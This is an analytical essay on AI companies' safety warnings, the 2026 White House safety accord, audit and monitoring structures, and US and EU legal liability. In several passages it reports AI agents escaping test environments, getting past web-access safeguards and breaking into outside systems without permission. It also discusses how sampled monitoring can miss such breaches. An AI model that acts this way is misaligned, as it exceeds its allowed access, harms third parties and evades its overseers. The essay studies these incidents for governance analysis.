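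The companies may have wanted a body without enforcement power all along, or they may have settled for one because the administration would not help. The evidence so far favors the second reading. The executive order failed inside the government, and OpenAI was supporting a bill on mandatory evaluators that same month. The companies' motives would be easier to judge if they published the penalties they would accept from their own watchdog.

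Smaller competitors had a different complaint. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate". Hassabis had proposed exempting all models below the frontier and giving open-source developers a place on the board, so his version would have done Cohere little harm. But his intentions matter much less than whether the companies' version keeps those protections.

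Selfish motives are also too easy to find. Critics of Amodei argued that a slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead. In July Google was behind, and had postponed its newest flagship model because it did poorly on some coding tests, so a critic could argue that Hassabis wanted a body with the power to slow everyone down so that Google could catch up. If both leading and trailing count as proof of self-interest, critics can't use the accusation to tell a selfish proposal from an honest one.

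### Speaking against one's own interest

A 1966 experiment suggests that people are more easily persuaded by a speaker who argues against his own interest. The psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students a newspaper interview about the criminal courts. Some read an interview with a respected public official, and others read one with a convicted criminal called Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano. Napolitano persuaded almost nobody when he argued for more lenient courts, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stricter courts and tougher sentences. The students had no reason to admire him, but they could not see why a criminal would argue for harsher treatment unless he believed in it.

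Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken refined the idea in 1978. Participants read a speech in which a politician took the environmental side in a dispute over a company polluting a river. Some learned beforehand that he had a business background or was addressing a pro-business audience, while others learned that his background or audience was environmentalist. The speech changed more opinions when it contradicted what participants expected him to say.

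Eagly and colleagues distinguished two reasons to discount a speaker. A speaker with a *reporting bias* won't say what he thinks, perhaps because it would upset the audience or cost him money. A speaker with a *knowledge bias* is honest but has seen only part of the evidence. A listener may suspect an AI executive of both. Amodei has worked on AI for twelve years, often alongside people who share his fears, so he could be sincere about the danger and still overestimate it.

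More recent research suggests the effect also holds in politics. Adam Berinsky tested ways of correcting the false rumour that the 2010 American health care law would set up "death panels" to decide which old people deserved treatment. Corrections worked best when they came from a Republican politician, whose party stood to gain from the rumour.

The important factor in these experiments is how likely the speaker would have been to make the statement if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a danger from AI is serious, and that 80% of executives would warn about it if it were. If a warning would badly hurt their companies, perhaps only 20% would give one when the danger was not serious. Hearing a warning should then raise the listener's estimate from 30% to about 63%. But if warnings attract investors or favourable rules, perhaps 70% would give one even when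 the danger was not serious, and the estimate should rise only to about 33%.

An executive's warning can fall into either category, and a single essay can contain both kinds. Amodei's claim that AI agents might soon take over the internet could frighten customers, but it also implies that Anthropic's products are extremely powerful. His call for common rules would require little change from the company if it already follows most of them. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account the proposal is not much of a sacrifice. But he admitted that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic. That admission is closer to Napolitano's plea for tougher sentences, since it could only embarrass the company.

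Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Because he gave up his job there, he is less likely than any chief executive to have a reporting bias (saying something other than what he believes). He may still have the same knowledge bias (skewed beliefs) as his former colleagues.

The effect can also weaken with repetition. In the experiments, the speaker surprised people. Someone who first heard an AI executive warn of disaster in 2023 may have been surprised too, but by 2026 many people expected such warnings from Amodei.

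Nobody seems to have published a good experiment on whether people respond differently to a warning about AI depending on who gives it. Such an experiment would show everyone the same warning but attribute it to a chief executive for some people, a professor for others, and an employee who had resigned for the rest. Existing studies mostly examine the message. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and reported in 2025 that headlines about existential risk did not make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. This counts against the theory that executives can use talk of extinction to distract the public from problems such as bias and misinformation, but the experiment did not test whether the speaker's identity matters.

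*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation about AI existential risk. The median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to an existential catastrophe rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. People who already knew more about the subject tended to change their estimates less. An audience that starts at 50% is unlikely to resemble the general public. Because everyone attended the same event, the study also can't separate the effect of the speakers from that of their arguments.

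### Three in four don't trust them

Most Americans say they don't trust the people giving these warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey published on 30 September, found that 24% of adults had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, including only 3% who had a lot. Another 74% had not so much trust or none at all, including 45% who had none.

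Yet many of the same people agreed with what the leaders had been saying. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards had 86% support, even if it slowed development.

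If 74% of Americans distrust the leaders and 77% want them to slow down or stop, at least 51% must do both. At least 60% distrust the leaders and support mandatory independent standards. Distrust of AI executives doesn't stop people from worrying about AI, and may be one reason they want someone else to check its safety.

The poll can't show how people judged a particular statement, such as Amodei's essay or Altman's testimony. Its question covered leaders as a group, so a respondent who admires Hassabis and detests Musk had to give one answer for both. "Trust" is also ambiguous. One person may doubt that executives tell the truth, while another thinks they are truthful but would put profits first, which is Karpf's view of Amodei. Others may have noticed that the companies' actions on safety fall short of what they say, as the AI Safety Index found.

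People who generally distrust a speaker may still believe him when he argues against his own interest, as students did with a convicted criminal in a study by Walster and colleagues. Conversely, someone who likes Altman may ignore his views on regulation because they have changed so often. A single poll also can't show whether the warnings raised or lowered trust. Quinnipiac ran its poll soon after news of rogue AI agents, public resignations and weeks of argument about a slowdown, any of which could have affected the answers.

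## The September 2026 Joint Commitment and public opinion

On 29 September 2026, the day before Quinnipiac published its poll, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new safety pledge at the White House. They agreed to put four layers of checks around their most capable models. No law required them to, and President Trump, who also signed, told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

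The pledge is a good test of whether self-regulation weakens the demand for law, because that demand was already substantial. Most Americans were worried about AI, and a bill in the House of Representatives proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies.

### An unpublished rulebook and a bad summer

In June, Trump had changed course on AI with an executive order on reviewing frontier models, the most capable ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, added that democratic institutions should keep developing safety frameworks, with "broad stakeholder input".

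The next framework had fairly narrow input. In early August the White House reviewed a voluntary AI model-evaluation scheme with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, then declined to publish it. Smaller developers were unhappy. In *Fortune*, Nolan (2026) described critics' fear that Washington "may be quietly deciding who gets a head start".

A developer who knows the test questions can train a model to answer them, which can be a good reason to keep the questions secret. But officials could still have published the list of dangers and what a company had agreed to do if its model failed. Without that information, outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had kept to the scheme, and a small developer couldn't prepare for it.

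Meanwhile, AI models kept breaking into other organizations' systems during testing, which companies had long cited as evidence of their care. The best-known case was the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. That same week in August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered outside systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

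### Two names for two pages

Trump published the pledge on his social network, Truth Social. It has one page of text, one page of signatures and two names: the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The second name is misleading. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, that researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but here it just means AI. Trump prefers the term, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. He also asked Congress to write the new name into law, but did not ask it to do the same for the safety measures.

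Five chief executives signed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI on the day Sam Altman spoke at the company's developer conference. All the companies except xAI had signed the 2023 pledge. Microsoft and Amazon had signed in 2023 but did not sign in 2026, although Microsoft had taken part in the August review.

### Four layers of checking

The signatories begin by stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The words "its own" are important because Amodei had asked two weeks earlier for common limits on the whole industry's pace, and the accord has none. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

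The table combines Mascellino's account of the four points with the wording in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

| Layer | What the company should do | Who does the checking | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways" | The staff who run the controls | How much monitoring is enough, and what happens if a model proves dangerous |
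| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes the faults | Other staff of the same company | Whether the team can delay a release |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Whoever the company appoints | Who is qualified, and how much access they get |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from everyone above and see that faults get fixed | The directors | How independent they must be of the company's founder or main shareholder |

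Financial firms have long used this arrangement, separating the people who run controls from the people who check them. After the Enron fraud, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required America's listed companies to have independent audit committees, and required the larger ones to hire an outside auditor to assess their financial controls. It seems sensible to use the same arrangement for AI.

However, financial auditors also have accounting rules, so they can say that a company's books are wrong. They have their own regulator, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The six companies have copied the organisational structure of financial auditing, but not its rules, regulator or criminal penalties.

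I would expect no reader to notice the most serious gap on a first reading, which is in the phrase "as intended".

A control can work as a company intended and still be nearly useless. Suppose a company decides to review a random 1% of what its AI agents do during tests. The internal team and the auditor both confirm that staff are reviewing 1%, and the board committee receives two clean reports. If an agent then breaks into another company's servers in a single session, there is a 99% chance that nobody reviews that session.

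Four layers also offer less protection than four independent checks would. If each layer independently had a 70% chance of spotting a fault, all four together would miss fewer than one fault in 100. But the internal team, the auditor and the directors may see little beyond what the company's monitoring recorded. If the monitoring misses 30% of faults and nobody has another way to find them, the four layers together will miss at least 30%.

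The structure does address a problem at OpenAI, though. Employees there who worried about monitoring had e-mailed executives who wanted to release models on time. A checking team that reports to independent directors would have given them somebody else to tell. OpenAI also admitted that it had missed or failed to act on warning signs for weeks, and a team whose whole job is to chase unfixed faults might have done better. The structure would work less well at a company where one person can replace the directors, such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes.

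Signing probably required little of the companies. In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that these practices don't always work. For instance, the model behind the Hugging Face breach had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They can draw on a framework for AI safety audits that a start-up called AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies. But the companies that made the promise still have to decide for themselves much of what it requires.

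In the meantime, outsiders can check a few things, such as whether each company names its auditor and the members of its board committee, but they may not learn what the auditor finds. Mascellino and Deutscher both go through all four points, and neither mentions a deadline or a duty to publish the results. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report came out three weeks after the signing and shows that a company can let an outsider publish.

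### "Morally binding"

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding". He announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The comparison is strange because courts enforce constitutions. Most people would say that any sincere promise is morally binding, so the phrase adds nothing to the companies' obligations, though it does suggest that those obligations are only moral.

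In a scathing commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), *Newsweek* argued that AI cannot conceive of morality and that morality is perhaps the last word anyone would associate with corporate boardrooms. The point about AI is misplaced, since the commitment binds executives and not their models. The point about boardrooms is more of a jibe than an argument, but there is a real problem behind it. Unlike the other party to a contract, the public cannot sue a company that breaks the commitment and can only complain.

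Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. This is an odd claim, since the agreement relies on outside auditors. The audits will be of little use if outsiders can't understand the models, and if they can, a government inspector with the right training could do the same work.

On misuse, Trump said "we are going to nab them" and listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Those agencies are good at catching criminals, but no criminal was behind the summer's incidents, in which the models broke into other systems during the companies' own tests.

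### A start, or the end of the matter?

The participants disagreed about what they had accomplished. Amodei called the accord "a start" and said that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. Zuckerberg also called it a start and told reporters that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do". David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

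The text allows both readings. The companies write that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but that they commit to them regardless. Committing regardless is useful because it stops a company from saying that it is waiting for Congress. But the remark about laws sets no date or condition, so a company that never supports a law will not have broken its word.

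Zuckerberg spoke about the need to build public confidence that AI works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". He may be right over ten years, since a serious disaster could set the industry back a long way. But innovation and safety do conflict in the month before a launch, as they did when OpenAI executives told worried staff that testing had to move quickly.

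The signatures are weak evidence of the companies' sincerity, because the president could reward or punish each company. Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell its best chips in China. Anthropic had lost a court case against the Pentagon four days earlier and was still fighting the administration. A company in that position might sign a two-page document whether or not it cared about safety. Amodei's signature also isn't evidence that he had given up on a slowdown, since he could sign a weak agreement and still argue for a stronger one.

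The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, gave the accord a qualified welcome. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, says it charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation and is "in many ways a positive step", but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Libertarians usually prefer private rules to public ones, so this reservation is more informative than the welcome.

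### The case for liability

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach. In remarks to NPR that Duball quotes, he said the "only way" to reduce the risks was "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change to the race between developers, a race he said harms the American people.

A hypothetical example illustrates Pascal's point about who bears the costs. Suppose a precaution costs a company $20 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 1%. That prevents $40 million of expected harm, so the precaution is worth taking, and a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will take it. But if victims recover their losses only a quarter of the time, the precaution saves the company just $10 million, and the company does better to skip it. A voluntary pledge would change the decision only if keeping it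 were worth at least another $10 million to the company, for instance in customers who would otherwise leave.

Liability is also limited because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Beyond that point, the prospect of a worse disaster gives it no further financial reason to be careful. Regulation can help because it applies before anything goes wrong. Pascal's "only way" still seems too strong, since outside evaluators had already exposed some problems without any legal power. His claim is easier to defend if he means that nobody should rely on voluntary checks alone.

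No federal AI law was close to passing when the accord was signed. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress remained at an impasse and Trump continued to oppose legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". State legislatures were still passing laws, but mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. In the short run, the alternative to the accord was probably no federal rule at all. The accord could still do harm later if members of Congress used it as a reason to override the states.

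### The pledge on electricity bills

Trump had held a similar event in March 2026, when Amazon and other technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which was meant to stop data centres from raising other people's electricity bills. In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), one supporter says that prices will fall when AI companies pay for upgrades to the grid and sell it their spare power. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said he was "proud to have signed".

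The companies may have signed partly for the publicity, but if a company pays for a power line to improve its image, the neighbours benefit just as much.

It is also easier to check whether companies have kept the electricity pledge, because state regulators already have the legal power to examine many utilities' costs and decide which customers pay them. The AI accord has no equivalent public authority, and each company appoints its own auditor. Household bills are a poor way to check the electricity pledge. If a data centre needed a $500 million upgrade and the utility spread the cost over 2 million households and 20 years, each household would pay about $1 a month before interest, which nobody would notice among the effects of fuel prices and the weather.

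The electricity pledge did not end the argument over data centres. At the end of September, *Newsweek* reported a nationwide backlash that had forced election candidates to address unfamiliar issues. The backlash might have been worse without the pledge, but its persistence over six months suggests that a White House ceremony doesn't easily calm people who think they are paying for somebody else's product.

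### Did the accord reduce the demand for a law?

In the Walmart experiment, people who thought somebody was already fixing the problem tended to want regulation less. People who think AI companies write rules mainly for their own benefit are unlikely to conclude from the accord that somebody is fixing the problems with AI. The president's name on the accord may have made it more credible to his supporters and less credible to his opponents.

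In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported mandatory independent standards for AI companies. The poll is a useful record of opinion at about the time of the signing, but it came out the day after, so few if any respondents could have heard of the accord when they answered.

An ordinary follow-up poll would probably be too small to detect a change in that figure caused by the accord. If 30% of adults heard about the accord, and hearing about it lowered their support for mandatory standards by 5 percentage points, national support would fall by 1.5 points, from 86% to 84.5%. A pollster would need nearly 9,000 people in each poll to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that drop. With 1,000 in each, the pollster would miss it about five times in six.

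A larger drop would be easier to detect, but its cause would be just as hard to identify. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI had disregarded its employees' warnings. Within two weeks, the company was defending its dismissal of three safety researchers. Both stories probably increased support for regulation, so they could have hidden any decrease that the accord caused. Pollsters also word their questions differently. People may support "independent safety standards" and oppose "government regulation" in the same week, so comparing answers to two such questions would not measure the accord's effect.

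Asking people whether they have heard of the accord wouldn't solve this either, because those who follow the news differ from those who don't. It would be better to show the accord, which is short enough to read in full, to a random half of a sample and ask everyone about the same bill, as Kim and colleagues did with Walmart's marketing material. Researchers could also tell some participants that the companies had promised outside audits and others that no one would enforce the promise, to see which fact matters more.

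One reason to expect a larger effect than Walmart's is that Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effect when every company joined, and six famous executives around one table can look like the whole industry. But Microsoft, Amazon and every foreign developer were missing.

The response from activists and officials is easier to observe. In the same newsletter that covered the accord, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote about Team Human, a new campaign that wants countries to agree to slow AI development. Its founders evidently did not think the companies' promises were enough. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The government became more active on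 AI after the accord, although a task force can't impose the duties that a law could.

The reaction of members of Congress matters most here and is the hardest to judge. A member who already opposed a bill can now cite the accord instead of giving the real reason, which would make it look as if the accord had preempted the bill even though it hadn't changed any votes. The accord would have made a difference only to undecided members. They could also use it to argue for a bill, by asking the six companies why they object to a law that requires what they have already promised to do.

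## Courts, regulators and investors as readers

Nobody can sue the six companies simply for breaking the Joint Commitment. But a company that publishes a promise also makes a statement about itself, and American law punishes some false statements even when the speaker had no duty to make them.

Courts and regulators ask what a company claimed, whether the claim was false, and whether a reasonable person could have relied on it. They spend less time than critics do on why the company made the claim. Investors ask the same questions as courts and regulators, then try to estimate the financial consequences.

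### What makes a statement deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, said in 1983 that it considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so a company can violate section 5 with a safety page that it believes is entirely true.

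In 2024 the FTC took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and it agreed to pay $193,000.

Promises are harder to judge than descriptions, because a company can mean a promise when it makes it and break it later. A privacy policy is fairly easy to judge because it describes what the company does now. If the policy states that the company deletes data after 30 days, but the company keeps it for a year, the policy is false for as long as it stays on the website. A pledge about a model that does not exist yet can't be checked this way, because there is no current practice to compare it with.

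The FTC can't usually fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012 without a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement.

On 14 October 2026 the FTC served OpenAI and Anthropic with civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by campaigners critical of the company, the FTC wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The agency could use these to compare what the companies published with what their staff did. Wang and colleagues could not make that comparison when they scored the White House commitments.

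### Better pizza and codes of ethics

Puffery is praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it, and nobody can win a lawsuit over it. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was, on its own, puffery because nobody can measure "better".

In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California applied similar reasoning to corporate ethics. Mark Hurd, the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, had publicly promoted its code of ethics before he resigned over violations of the company's standards. Shareholders argued that the code had misled them. The court disagreed, calling such a code "inherently aspirational", and worried that ruling otherwise could turn all corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud. Christensen and colleagues value aspirational talk because other people can hold a company to it, but this court treated the code's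 aspirational nature as a reason not to hold the company liable.

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy contains both kinds of wording that Williams and Freund describe. Anthropic lists safety measures that the whole industry should take and says it will "strive to advance these recommendations". It also commits to publishing a Risk Report covering "all publicly deployed models" every three to six months.

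| Question | "Strive to advance these recommendations" | A Risk Report every three to six months |
|---|---|---|
| What would show that it was false? | Very little, unless Anthropic worked against the recommendations | Seven months without a report, or a report that omits a public model |
| Could a reasonable customer rely on it? | Probably not, since one meeting with a senator might count as striving | Yes, for example a bank that has to assess its suppliers |
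| Would it affect a purchase? | Hard to prove | Possibly, though a report two weeks late would probably not matter |
| Likely treatment in court | Puffery or aspiration | A claim that could support a deception case |

These are predictions, since no court seems to have ruled on either sentence, but they show how the law can reward vagueness. Suppose a company expects that promising a report every six months would bring in $5 million of extra business, but sees a 20% chance of missing a deadline and paying $30 million in legal fees and settlements. On average, the promise would lose $1 million. If "we will strive to report regularly" brings in $2 million and carries no legal risk, a sensible lawyer will recommend it. The company might publish the same reports either way, but with the vaguer wording its customers would know less about what to expect.

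Courts have a decent reason to excuse puffery, because companies would stop publishing ideals if courts treated every one as a guarantee. A legislature can avoid this problem by requiring companies to be specific.

### From framework to legal duty

Williams and Freund note that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on the companies' own safety frameworks. California was the first American state to act, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) describes the bill's approach as "trust, but verify". New York followed with the RAISE Act, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also includes Illinois among these states.

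| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties? | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
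| What must they publish? | A framework on danger thresholds, safeguards, security and governance, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Less; the details mostly go to the EU's AI Office |
| What is a violation? | Failing to publish, breaking their own framework, making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or not reporting a critical incident within 15 days | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Failing to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it or report serious incidents |
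| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's biggest change is to require large developers to comply with the frameworks they write. If a developer doesn't, the attorney general can seek a penalty without finding a consumer the company misled. The developer can still rewrite its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

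Companies still have a reason to be vague, because they are less likely to break a commitment that promises little. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it sets its danger thresholds, but does not let officials reject a threshold as too high. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that its framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks.

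Under European law, a provider must assess and reduce systemic risks whatever its own framework says, so weakening the framework's wording does not reduce that duty. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, requires a safety framework. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

Companies can also separate their voluntary commitments from their legal obligations. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it introduces as "our voluntary framework". A breach of the policy is therefore not necessarily a breach of SB 53. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is harder to avoid because it covers whatever the company writes, though it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

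The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Three per cent of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion.

Industry pressure is part of the reason. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that California's bill lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Negotiations with the governor cut both by nine-tenths. A small penalty can still matter if customers notice it or if a company breaks its framework more than once.

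### A hack that the safety law did not cover

Pho (2026) explains in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident, which had looked like the law's obvious first test. Most incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody in this incident. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Wiener, who sponsored both bills, told Pho that the veto was a mistake.

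California is investigating the incident. The California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. It is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. A subpoena can require a company to hand over internal e-mails, including those in which staff warned executives before the breach.

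Most of the enforcement the public can see so far consists of investigations and demands for documents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. After the breach, OpenAI asked Newsom to strengthen the law with shutdown controls and independent audits. This request is more specific than those executives usually make, and it will be easier to hold the company to it if a bill appears.

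On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI's company and foundation in San Francisco. Duball calls this a class action, but other reports describe a suit by the non-profit. LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission or causing someone else to (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Constantin reports that the group wants a court order against further hacking (*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

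OpenAI could say that its agents did the hacking and nobody at the company told them to. A California law in force since January removes part of that defence by barring developers from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST may still have to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (2026) describes LASST's allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. OpenAI's admission that it had missed or failed to act on warning signs could support either side, depending on whether the company saw the signs and ignored them.

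LASST could face a bigger obstacle because the law on autonomous AI refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. The suit is at an early stage, and a judge could dismiss it without deciding whether OpenAI was responsible.

LASST's main claim does not depend on any promise, and would be much the same if OpenAI had never published a safety framework. Such documents could still matter as evidence, because a company that has written at length about agents escaping control will struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. This gives cautious lawyers another reason to prefer short documents.

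### What OpenAI promised a state and a donor

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. It first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. OpenAI signed an agreement with California that left its original non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The foundation has a safety committee that can stop the release of a model. Unlike the White House pledges, this agreement is with an official who can go to court.

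A year later the *OpenAI Report Card* judged that the company had met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". OpenAI had a year to add one director who sat only on the foundation's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. That made two such directors out of 11. The other nine also sit on the board of the for-profit company, where they are supposed to put the mission ahead of investors.

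OpenAI had promised one independent director by late October and appointed one with real expertise on time, though the campaigners call the appointment a public relations move because it came amid the uproar over Hugging Face. If one director was too few, the fault lies with the agreement. The campaigners' complaint about the safety committee is stronger. The agreement requires the foundation to staff and fund the committee properly, but "properly" is vague enough for each side to claim to be right. Critics doubted as early as November 2025 that a handful of part-time directors could do the work.

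Some of the other complaints may not concern the agreement. The campaigners object that OpenAI removed safety from its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams, including its Preparedness team shortly before the breach. These are good reasons to distrust the company, but an attorney general would still need to find a clause it broke.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, tried to enforce a much older promise. He argued that its leaders had betrayed a commitment to run it as a non-profit for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI denied that any binding "founding agreement" existed. Fortune (2026) reports that a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May. The verdict does not show that OpenAI kept to its mission, since a donor can lose for unrelated reasons, such as suing too late.

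Musk lost, but outsiders learned a good deal from the trial, and its evidence reached officials who can act on it. Former board members testified that Sam Altman had misled them. The campaigners drew on trial documents about executives' personal investments and put Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. A House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, to look into Altman's dealings.

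### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the SEC. If the prospectus contains a materially false or misleading statement, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. Warnings offer some protection, because it is harder for investors to complain about a danger that was disclosed to them. A company that wants to reassure its customers therefore still has a reason to stress the risks in its prospectus.

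Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words of risk factors in it, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warns that capabilities may advance "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Until February, Anthropic had promised to pause in roughly that situation.

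On its Transparency Hub, a set of public web pages, Anthropic describes "how we are meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's more cautious statement to investors that its safeguards "are incomplete, may be outdated", and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Both accounts can be true, but a customer who read only the web pages would expect more from the safeguards than an investor who read the filing.

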